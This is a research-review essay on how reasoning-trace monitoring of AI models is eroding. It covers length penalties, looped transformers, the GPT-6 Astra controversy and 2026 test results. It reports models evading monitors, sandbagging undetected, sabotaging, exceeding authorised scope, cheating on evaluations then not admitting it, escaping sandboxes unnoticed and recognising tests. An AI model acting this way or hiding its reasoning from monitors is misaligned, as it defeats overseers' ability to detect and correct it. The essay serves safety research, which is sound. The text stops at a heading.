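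A better monitor can make up for only some of what is lost when reasoning gets shorter. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes gpt-oss models trained with faulty rewards. Monitors caught the cheating when the traces were long enough to include a draft of the answer, but missed it when the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the scores by only about 0.1 on average.

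### Why the results differ

The researchers were looking for different things in the traces. A model can admit in one sentence that a user's politics affected its answer, so the admission can remain after a 70% cut. Setting out every step of a hard science problem may take most of a long trace, so a judge checking for every step will detect omissions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues make a similar point, that some explanations take more text than others. The strength of the penalty also matters. In their medical test, moderate shortening did little harm, but the tightest target did clear harm.

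The training tasks may also have made the results look better. The models learned to be brief on mathematics problems, which contained no user to please and no misleading colleague, so training never rewarded them for leaving out a sentence that gave away bad behaviour. A developer that penalises length on coding tasks, where models sometimes cheat, would directly reward them for omitting sentences like "That isn't really a fix". The sycophancy result is therefore good evidence that brevity learned on harmless tasks need not hide misbehaviour elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about brevity learned while misbehaving.

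### Whether small models are a good guide

Length pressure is probably riskier for the largest and most capable commercial models than for these test models. A model with four billion parameters needs many of its written steps to solve a competition problem, so it loses reward if it drops them. A stronger model can do more of the problem without writing it down, and a length penalty rewards it for doing so. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text before reasoning training could also solve more without writing anything down. They expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, although they call their measures imperfect.

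The small-model experiments also don't cover the agent tasks that worry safety teams most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test agents with hidden harmful goals, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough. A commercial coding agent may work for hours and make hundreds of tool calls, and we don't know whether a length penalty would remove the one passage that explains a harmful call.

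There is little evidence from the commercial models themselves. Monitorability fell on two sets of questions with hints during the training of o3, and Guan and colleagues think this was probably because the model came to write less on them. But a developer could lose some of its ability to monitor traces even if it kept them the same length from one model to the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, as reporting lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths".

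The reassuring results from small models are therefore a poor basis for shortening a frontier model's reasoning traces. The warnings are more likely to apply, because a stronger model can leave out more of its reasoning and still solve the task. A developer could find out whether shortening makes its own models harder to monitor by running the same monitorability tests before and after applying a length penalty.

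### The monitorability tax

A developer can also choose to pay for longer reasoning. OpenAI studied this choice in December 2025 by training a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much initial training compute as the smallest. It trained them all with the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, ran each at several reasoning effort settings, and compared the monitorability of models that performed equally well.

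OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could generally match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations, while a smaller model has to do more of it in text.

The smaller model cost more to run in this comparison because it wrote many more tokens. As an invented example, suppose the large model costs $20 per million tokens and solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, for $0.04. The small model costs $8 per million tokens but needs 10,000, for $0.08. The extra $0.04 is a monitorability tax, the cost a developer accepts to keep a model easier to monitor. At 10 million queries a day, the developer would pay an extra $400,000 daily.

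The developer could instead spend that extra money on letting the large model reason for longer. OpenAI found that the large model would then perform somewhat better than the small one but be much less monitorable. The tax can therefore also be a loss of capability. OpenAI describes that loss as small and says accepting it may become necessary as companies use stronger models for riskier work.

The exchange rate is provisional, partly because OpenAI trained each model only once. The medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others, which may have been chance. The performance tests covered the same fields as the training, so the small models might do worse on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time. In the invented case, the large model would finish in 20 seconds at 100 tokens a second, while the small one would take 50 seconds even at 200 tokens a second. A customer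 might mind the extra 30 seconds more than the $0.04.

### What the monitor costs

Monitoring also costs money. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, because a model can process an existing text all at once. If a monitor cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written, reading the 10,000-token trace from the opening example would cost $0.02, and writing 1,000 tokens of the monitor's own reasoning would add $0.01. The total of $0.03 would be 15% of the $0.20 the trace cost.

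A developer can lower this cost by using a cheaper monitor, as Baker and colleagues did when they had GPT-4o monitor the stronger o3-mini. It can also reserve the most expensive checks for suspicious cases. OpenAI points out that questioning a model after it has answered adds cost only when someone decides to look more closely.

The best-known figure for the cost of monitoring is 20% of compute, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an 18 August post about the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the post as saying "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is running a model rather than training it, so the figure is a share of the compute used for the inference OpenAI monitors, not of all its compute. A later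 Next Web article, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), mentions "a 20% compute cost" without that qualification.

If OpenAI monitored a quarter of all its computing in this way, the 20% extra cost would come to 5% of the total, but the company has not said what share it monitors. In August, the system covered all use of Astra, as well as training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above could use tools. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. The 20% covers the system's other layers, such as the probes, as well as reading traces.

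Shorter traces would also reduce this cost, because the monitor would have less to read. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of the 10 million queries in the opening example, it would cost $400,000 a day with the full traces and $160,000 after the 60% cut. A developer that looked only at its budget would see a further saving of $240,000 a day, but shortening the traces might also remove the evidence the monitor needs.

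## Reasoning inside the network instead of in text

A length penalty rewards a model for writing less, but it doesn't change how much computation the network can do between one written token and the next. A developer can increase that amount by redesigning the network. The model can then reason with less text, but its internal reasoning takes the form of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably.

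### How much fits between two tokens

In a hypothetical model with 100 layers, information passes through the layers in order for each token, so the model can do at most 100 steps in which each depends on the last. A problem that needs 1,000 such steps takes at least ten passes through the network, and the model has to write out its intermediate results as text between passes.

Looking back at earlier tokens doesn't get around this limit, because what layer 59 worked out for them can reach layer 10 only through the written text. A token chosen from 200,000 possibilities also carries less than 18 bits of information. The vector at the top layer, the list of numbers the network has computed, might hold 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. The model probably uses only part of that capacity, but it still has to discard most of what it has worked out each time it writes a token.

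Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this limit into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* sets its own, fairly permissive rules for what counts as readable and gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

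depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

Here d is the length of the vector, n is the number of tokens the model can look back over, and both logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms appear because Redwood counts operations that combine two numbers into one. Adding 8,192 numbers in pairs takes 13 rounds, since each round halves the count. If the invented model can look back over 131,072 tokens, its depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Redwood found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

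Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate this measure before training starts, so it ignores most of what training does to the trace. A length penalty could lead the model to write unreadable abbreviations, and its depth would still be 8,600.

### Using the same layers twice

Recurrent depth increases the number of steps without adding layers. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through 22 layers. An ordinary model would then choose the next token, but Nanbeige first runs the vector through the same 22 layers again, using the same weights. The second pass starts from the output of the first, so it can build on it. Researchers call such a model a looped transformer.

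If the invented model used its 100 layers twice for every token, it could do 200 sequential steps per token, or 200,000 over a trace of 1,000 tokens. Without looping, it would need 2,000 tokens to do the same number of steps. A developer could therefore get the same sequential computation from a trace half as long.

These figures are an upper bound on sequential computation and don't measure how much hidden reasoning takes place. A layer may add nothing to the relevant chain of steps, and the second pass may only refine the choice of word. One reader of the LessWrong discussion *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* examined Ouro-2.6B, a small ByteDance model that uses its layers four times. For more than 95% of tokens, the model would have written the same token after every pass. Many of the remaining changes affected only phrasing. The test was informal and covered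 one small model, but it shows why doubling the depth needn't double a model's hidden reasoning.

### Coconut and the looped model of 2025

Looping, which means applying the same layer repeatedly, is older than reasoning models. The Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, looped one layer and could stop sooner for some tokens than for others. Two later designs shaped the current debate.

Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, lets a model reason without words. The network feeds the vector from its top layer back into its first layer as the next input, in place of a token, and can repeat this many times before it returns to text. Each of these steps adds another full pass to the depth of the computation, so by Redwood's count 1,000 steps make it 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

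Training makes the vectors harder to read. Choosing a token interrupts the training signal, because a small change in the network's numbers usually doesn't change which token is chosen. Passing a vector to the next step doesn't interrupt the signal, so training can adjust the vector by tiny amounts to make it more useful to that step. Nothing in this process favours vectors with a meaning that people would recognise.

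In 2025, Geiping and colleagues published a looped model, later known as Huginn, that still writes ordinary tokens. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers: two at the start, four that it repeats and two at the end. Each repeat also receives the output of the first two layers, so information about the input stays available throughout. The researchers varied the number of repeats at random during training so that users could choose the number when running the model. With 32 repeats, a vector passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64, 260 layers.

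According to Raschka, Huginn's results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, improved little after about eight repeats, while its results on school mathematics and programming kept improving. Tasks with more steps that depend on earlier ones seem to benefit from the extra repeats, as we would expect if looping replaces some written reasoning.

The important difference between the two designs is how long the model can compute without writing text. A looped transformer normally writes each token before moving on to the next, while Coconut can continue without writing for as long as its designers allow. A third design, the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, writes a token at every step but also passes the top layer's vector to the next step. Its trace may look normal, but the model can carry reasoning from step to step without writing it down. The table applies each design to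 the hypothetical 100-layer model.

| Design | What the first layer receives next | Layers in a row without depending on text | Depth by Redwood's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The written token | 100 | 8,600 |
| All layers used twice | The vector once, then the written token | 200 | 17,200 |
| Coconut, 1,000 silent steps | The vector every time | 100,000 | 8.6 million |
| Full-bandwidth, 1,000 tokens | The written token and the vector together | 100,000 | 8.6 million |

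A monitor might still get some information from the loops. If a developer trains a model to stop after different numbers of passes, the vector after each pass has to be good enough to produce a token. Readers of the LessWrong post who had worked with Huginn reported that they could decode these intermediate vectors. A developer could log the decoded words and show a monitor where they changed. One of the readers still thought this was much worse than a written trace, because it gives isolated tokens instead of a connected argument.

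### What a company gains

A looped model reuses its layers, so it can do more computation with the same stored weights. The newsletter Understanding AI says that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers. The looped model would need much less memory for its weights.

About a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters convert tokens to vectors and back, and the other 2.25 billion are in its 22 looped layers. A version with 44 separate layers would need twice as many layer parameters, for a total of 5.25 billion. At two bytes per parameter, that version would take up 10.5 gigabytes, compared with 6 for the looped one. The saving matters most on a phone or a single chip. In a large data centre, many customers share one copy of the weights, so the saving per customer is smaller.

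*Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka discusses, found that repeating a model's layers (looping) improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed how much information it could memorise. A company could therefore use looping to improve a model's reasoning without paying to store more knowledge.

The best recent evidence on larger models is *SMELT*, a September 2026 study of how looped models scale. It used models of up to 54 billion parameters, not counting those that handle tokens, and ran the middle half of the layers twice. A 100-layer model looped this way would take 150 steps per token. For a fair comparison, the looped and ordinary models had about the same computing per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens. *SMELT* estimated that the looped models would need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. On a hypothetical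 $1 billion training run, that would save $68 million to $180 million.

That is a good reason to adopt the design, though the press has claimed far more. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, says that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% for the same performance, but does not name the studies. Some comparisons may count only stored parameters, where large savings are easier to get.

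Looping may also let a model write fewer tokens, which lowers the price for customers who pay by the token. The provider saves less. In the earlier example, 1,000 tokens with 200 steps each take roughly as much computing as 2,000 tokens with 100 steps each. They also need about as much memory, because the model stores separate numbers for each pass. The provider benefits only if a second pass improves the answer more than another written token would.

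Kahn also mentions that reasoning inside the network would make the model harder for rivals to distil, since steps it never wrote can't appear in their training data. This protection would hold even if someone obtained the raw trace. But the developer's own monitor would lose the same steps, so this approach, unlike encryption, would reduce the developer's oversight.

### What looping costs

Reusing layers doesn't reduce the computation needed for each token. Nanbeige still does the work of 44 layers per token, and during training the corrections have to travel back through all 44. Its developers tried a third pass through the layers, which improved results slightly but made training slower and less stable. They also got better results by training the looped model from scratch than by converting an ordinary trained model, so a company can't easily add the technique to a model it already has.

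Other attempts to loop more often have run into similar problems. The LessWrong post cites a 2026 experiment in which ordinary looped models got worse between three and six passes and broke down at nine, although a modified version could train with twelve. It also says that the number of passes has fallen as models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026. Claude Fable wrote this summary of the research, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. Raschka's article independently gives four passes for Ouro and describes two in both Nanbeige and SMELT.

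Coconut's method is even harder to train at scale. An ordinary model can train on every position in a passage at once because the text already exists. Coconut has to compute the vectors it reasons with one at a time, since each depends on the one before. There is also no large supply of human thoughts in vector form to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that models know how to reason in words partly because they have read so much human reasoning.

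Saving memory is another reason for developers to experiment. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one store of past results between the two passes. This halved the memory used for earlier tokens, but the model did worse, so they dropped the idea. Some forms of sharing would also affect oversight. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, questions whether a small number of passes keeps the depth small. If the first pass on a new token could read what the last pass had stored for earlier tokens, results would travel from the top of the network to the bottom without going through text. The depth could then grow with every token, even in a model that loops only twice.

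### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These designs were mostly a research subject until 1 September 2026. On that day, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the model used recurrent depth. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the trace readable. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

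Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had just led Redwood's part of the Hugging Face investigation, and according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, he said that losing the traces would have greatly undermined it. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was also extremely concerned, but it-daily's *Traceability of AI thought processes* reports that he didn't know whether Astra's trace would be much harder to monitor. He worried that OpenAI could increase the looping later and destroy monitorability.

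Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He called the reporting "confused" and said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra looped. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source in The Information. Pachocki's reply neither confirmed nor denied it. |
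| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the trace readable | The Information's report. Kahn attributes the same claim to OpenAI researchers, but Pachocki's post doesn't mention looping. |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, with no figure for either model |
| Astra is less monitorable than earlier models | OpenAI's own documentation |
| Looping caused the decline | Not established. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence. |

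Later accounts often state the first claim as fact. Kahn and Understanding AI both do, but neither of these cites confirmation from OpenAI. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with more layers. A looped reasoning model loops before each token of its trace and still writes the trace, so Kahn's article is wrong to say that a looped model's only output in words is its final answer.

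### How reassuring a factor of two is

Pachocki's reply is a good answer to the fear that Astra already reasons silently for long stretches. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra would have the equivalent of at most about 200, far below the 100,000 listed for Coconut in the table. Astral Codex Ten adds that another company could reach the same depth by building an ordinary network with more layers, and critics would probably not object. The level of concern should depend on how many steps a model can take before it writes, however its designers provide them.

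But doubling depth would be a large change, because developers have added depth slowly. Redwood estimates that doubling it through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models. The LessWrong post mentions experiments on open models in which having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling in the length of task a model could do without writing out its reasoning. If looping worked equally well, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. According to the post, however, repeated layers will probably help less than new ones, and other differences between the models may have affected the result.

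There is also no agreed level at which depth becomes dangerous. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if no silent path exceeds 100,000 operations. He estimates that a pass through GPT-3, which had 96 layers, takes about 400 operations, so it could loop 250 times without exceeding the limit. His estimate works out to about four operations a layer, whereas Redwood's method gives 86 a layer for the invented model, which would pass 100,000 on its twelfth loop. Any limit on depth therefore has to specify how operations are counted.

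Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects to generous limits of this kind. He asked experts on circuit complexity, which studies what computations of a given depth can do, and they told him that a depth limit rules out very little unless it is very low. Ordinary models may already exceed any limit that would guarantee safety. If so, comparing Astra with GPT-4 can show that the risk has not risen sharply, but not that a model of either depth is unable to hide a plan.

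### Whether more looping will follow

Greenblatt replied to Pachocki that today's modest depth could be adjustable. OpenAI might be able to run the same model with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and get better results. He asked whether this was possible, whether Astra's ability to reason silently had jumped ahead of the trend, and whether the new design made it natural to add much more depth to the next model. He would be much less concerned if extra loops brought little improvement.

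Greenblatt soon thought he had seen worrying evidence on the second question. The Next Web quotes him as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". But a model can get better at this without looping, so his observation doesn't show whether OpenAI has a dial.

Users of Huginn, a looped model, can choose the number of loops after training. According to the LessWrong post, this flexibility is the main reason to worry more about looped models than about ordinary models of equal depth. A developer who wants more layers in an ordinary model has to spend the extra compute throughout training, and can't add layers when the model runs. With a looped model, the developer could save compute by training with few loops and increase the number later.

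The scaling research makes that seem less likely to happen soon. Nanbeige gained little from a third pass, and some models become unpredictable when they loop more often than they did in training. A company that wants the most ability for its money currently seems to have reason to stop at a few loops. But all the models in those experiments are much smaller than Astra, and better training methods could make more loops worthwhile.

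Several critics told Kahn that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own trace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI held back. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article based on TechCrunch's account of the original report, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique too. That claim is third-hand, and discussing a technique doesn't mean adopting it. But any of these companies could benefit from the savings, and a customer would have no obvious way to tell that a model had begun to loop.

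## How monitorable the models of 2026 are

Customers may be unable to tell whether a model loops, but researchers can test how much it can do without writing and how well it can control what it writes. OpenAI and UK AISI ran both kinds of test in 2026. The results were reassuring in March but much worse by September.

### Two indirect measures

Ideally, researchers would test monitors on models that pursue harmful goals of their own accord, and count how often the monitors catch them. Such models are hard to find, so researchers also measure two abilities that would help a model evade a monitor.

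No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Researchers often report it as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks the model gets right half the time. A model that answers straight away and solves half of six-minute problems has a horizon of six minutes. If misbehaviour takes less thought than that, the model might plan it without writing any of the plan in the trace.

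CoT controllability is a model's control over its own reasoning trace. Researchers measure it by adding an instruction about the reasoning to an ordinary problem and calculating the share of traces that follow the instruction. A model that can't avoid a particular word in its trace would probably also struggle to leave out a plan to cheat.

Neither score measures how often a model hides anything. A more capable model might still write down its plans, as the model in the invoice case did, but a reasoning trace with no sign of misbehaviour would be weaker evidence that it had behaved well.

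The no-CoT horizon can also understate the risk. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could hide, because a model could write out the harmless parts of a much longer task and do only the incriminating reasoning silently.

### Low control in March

In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks for measuring controllability. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to add a given word to every sentence. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, all 13 models in the study had trouble following such instructions.

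The models often understood their instructions. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted in its trace that it had already used it, and then used it four more times. The models had much more control over their final answers, with scores between 37.8% and 69.3%.

OpenAI's summary reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for models' control of their reasoning traces, while The Decoder reports 0.1% to 36.1%. The higher maximum belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. OpenAI's range apparently excludes it because it covers only "current" frontier models, but Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists it among the 13 models tested. The wider range therefore describes the whole experiment better, though most models scored below 10%.

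Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the effect shrank as the models grew. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. The score of one small Olmo model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

OpenAI concluded that models were unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring in this way for now, but it didn't know why their control was so poor or whether it would stay that way. It also warned that a narrow set of instructions could make control look better or worse than it was. As an early warning, it promised to publish a score with each new frontier model.

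### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months later. The table shows scores for five OpenAI models.

| Model | Length of trace | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

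Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens. Models control long traces less well, so the small rise between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may be due only to the change in length. Length can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 60.9%, because those three scores come from traces of similar size. Astra also tends to write less than Sol, so in ordinary use its traces will more often be short enough to control.

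OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, also includes direct tests of monitorability. When OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion, Astra's traces were less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra's shorter traces explain some of this difference, but Astra was still less monitorable than Sol at most trace lengths when traces of equal length were compared.

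In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage at OpenAI's request without alerting the company's internal monitors. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that in some cases Astra wrote much less when OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was reading the trace. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning, even at the highest effort settings.

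The sandbagging result is a particular problem for outside evaluators. METR used GPT-5's traces to help decide that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. That check would be much weaker for Astra. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reassuring if the model can fail deliberately and leave no sign of it.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text (steganography). When it asked Astra to solve a mathematics problem secretly while doing another task, a monitor that could see both the trace and the actions always detected it, though the monitor was set up to look for irrelevant mathematics. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. If so, the remaining risk depends on how much a model can do without writing.

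### Fewer flags from a less readable model

The same system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it more often does what its users and developer intend. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

We can't tell from the flags alone how much Astra's behaviour improved. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and the monitor still caught 80% of them, but also if it misbehaved in 80 tasks and the monitor caught only half. The more the monitor needs the trace to recognise misbehaviour, the more this matters. A deleted database is obvious from the tool calls, while an intention to mislead the user may not be.

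Tests in which the outcome is visible without the trace are better evidence, and OpenAI reports improvements on several of these, such as staying within authorised limits. But UK AISI found the opposite in simulated hacking tasks. Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when testers stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra often noted the limits of its task in its trace and then exceeded them, so a monitor could still have learned something important from the trace.

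Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the limits of monitoring. The evidence supports a real improvement in some kinds of behaviour, but the rate of misbehaviour may not have halved just because the number of flags did.

The decline apparently continued with the next release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Monitors with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning trace could still catch certain attempts at sabotage and escape.

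### Problems solved without writing

UK AISI gave Astra mathematics problems to answer without writing any working. AISI's first estimate, for the September system card, was a time horizon of about 30 minutes. AISI had little time for the test and warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would make the estimate too high.

In December, UK AISI estimated that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The highest figure for any model UK AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

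An independent test gave similar results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a broader set of tasks and estimated that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra got nearly all the tasks right. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and this set had too few.

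These scores are far above what researchers expected. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had forecast that horizons might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Redwood Research had measured GPT-5.5 at roughly three minutes across 43 benchmarks and found that horizons had doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, growing from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years and nine months. Even 8 minutes, the low end of the independent range, would be ahead of the forecast.

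The gain was clearest on tasks that need many steps in order, such as following a chain of references from one item to the next. Korbak and colleagues expected models to need written working memory for such tasks. A cyberattack is still very different from a mathematics problem, because it requires finding information as well as reasoning about it. But OpenAI argues that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning, and many more tasks fit that description for Astra than for GPT-5.5.

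UK AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. That fits the pattern in CoT-Control and suggests that traces from very long jobs remain the most useful to read. The test covered only explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit things without being asked.

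### Watching only the actions

As traces become less informative, developers will have to rely more on monitoring what agents do. UK AISI tested this kind of monitoring by having models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was 32% for an unidentified model that UK AISI calls DERWENT and below 15% for every earlier model tested.

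The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In 100 runs, it would therefore have tried 36 times and escaped unnoticed about 16 times. Excluding refusals makes sense for judging how well a monitor would do against a model that had already decided to escape, but the resulting figure doesn't measure how often a model would decide to.

The exclusion also makes it hard to compare models. If an earlier model never refused and escaped unnoticed in 14% of its attempts, its rate over all runs would also be 14%, close to the 16% for Mythos 5.2. Attempts succeed more often than they did with earlier models, but without those models' refusal rates, we can't tell whether undetected escapes have become more common over all runs.

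Some of the increase may also come from models getting better at breaking out, since an undetected escape requires both getting out and not raising an alarm. UK AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The 45% is therefore evidence of the risk in weak sandboxes with a single kind of monitor, but a poor estimate of what would happen in a well-protected company.

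Researchers asked the models to misbehave in the escape test, but an earlier UK AISI study looked at cheating that nobody had requested. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and that all five cheated. They often didn't reason about the cheating in their traces, and some wrote almost nothing at the step where they cheated. When testers asked them afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

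More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, which UK AISI took as a sign that training affects cheating more than ability does. That is encouraging, because developers can change how they train a model. The missing reasoning is less encouraging, because the models hadn't been told to hide anything and this was in July, before Astra or Mythos 5.2 came out.

### What UK AISI had expected

UK AISI had predicted a decline before it measured one. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It examined five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations and internal circuits, its form of memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are "likely to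 erode" unless someone intervenes effectively.

In a personal comment on the report, Jordan Taylor wrote that models that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example by reading their traces or because they admit it. He added that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what was coming. Two months later, UK AISI's own results on cheating showed that both methods could be unreliable for catching small shortcuts.

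In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The May conclusion gave a direction but no dates, so it is hard to say how far off it was. The forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 is easier to check, and Astra passed that mark more than a year early.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, and it is losing confidence in monitoring both traces and actions. If action-only monitors also catch a shrinking share of escapes, they are a less dependable substitute for reading the trace.

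### Anthropic's and Google's models

We know much less about how the three leading companies compare. OpenAI has published detailed results for Astra's trace, but the most striking figure for an Anthropic model comes from a test in which the monitor never saw the trace, so we can't use those two results to rank Astra and Mythos 5.2.

The figures for controllability are older. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score in CoT-Control, at 36.1%, while OpenAI's models scored close to zero. Redwood Research has suspected for some time that Claude models write down less of their important reasoning than OpenAI's do. OpenAI lost the lead it seemed to have in March with the release of Astra, at least on short traces.

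Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon, its model from September, is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技. The decline therefore extends beyond one company and one rumoured design. Google has disclosed less than OpenAI about the causes, and it has said only that monitorability fell, which gives customers little idea of how large the change was.

Models from both companies also recognise tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Researchers know to discount a model's good behaviour when its trace shows that it recognised the test, but they would not know to do so if the model recognised the test without writing it down.

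Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about monitorability. They looked for two indicators of the reasoning trace's quality (naturalness and faithfulness) and two of how well monitoring works (how much a monitor detects and how much the trace helps it). None of the three companies covered all four. Until they publish the same measures, differences in how monitorable their models appear may partly reflect how much each company chooses to disclose.

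### How much of the decline is a choice

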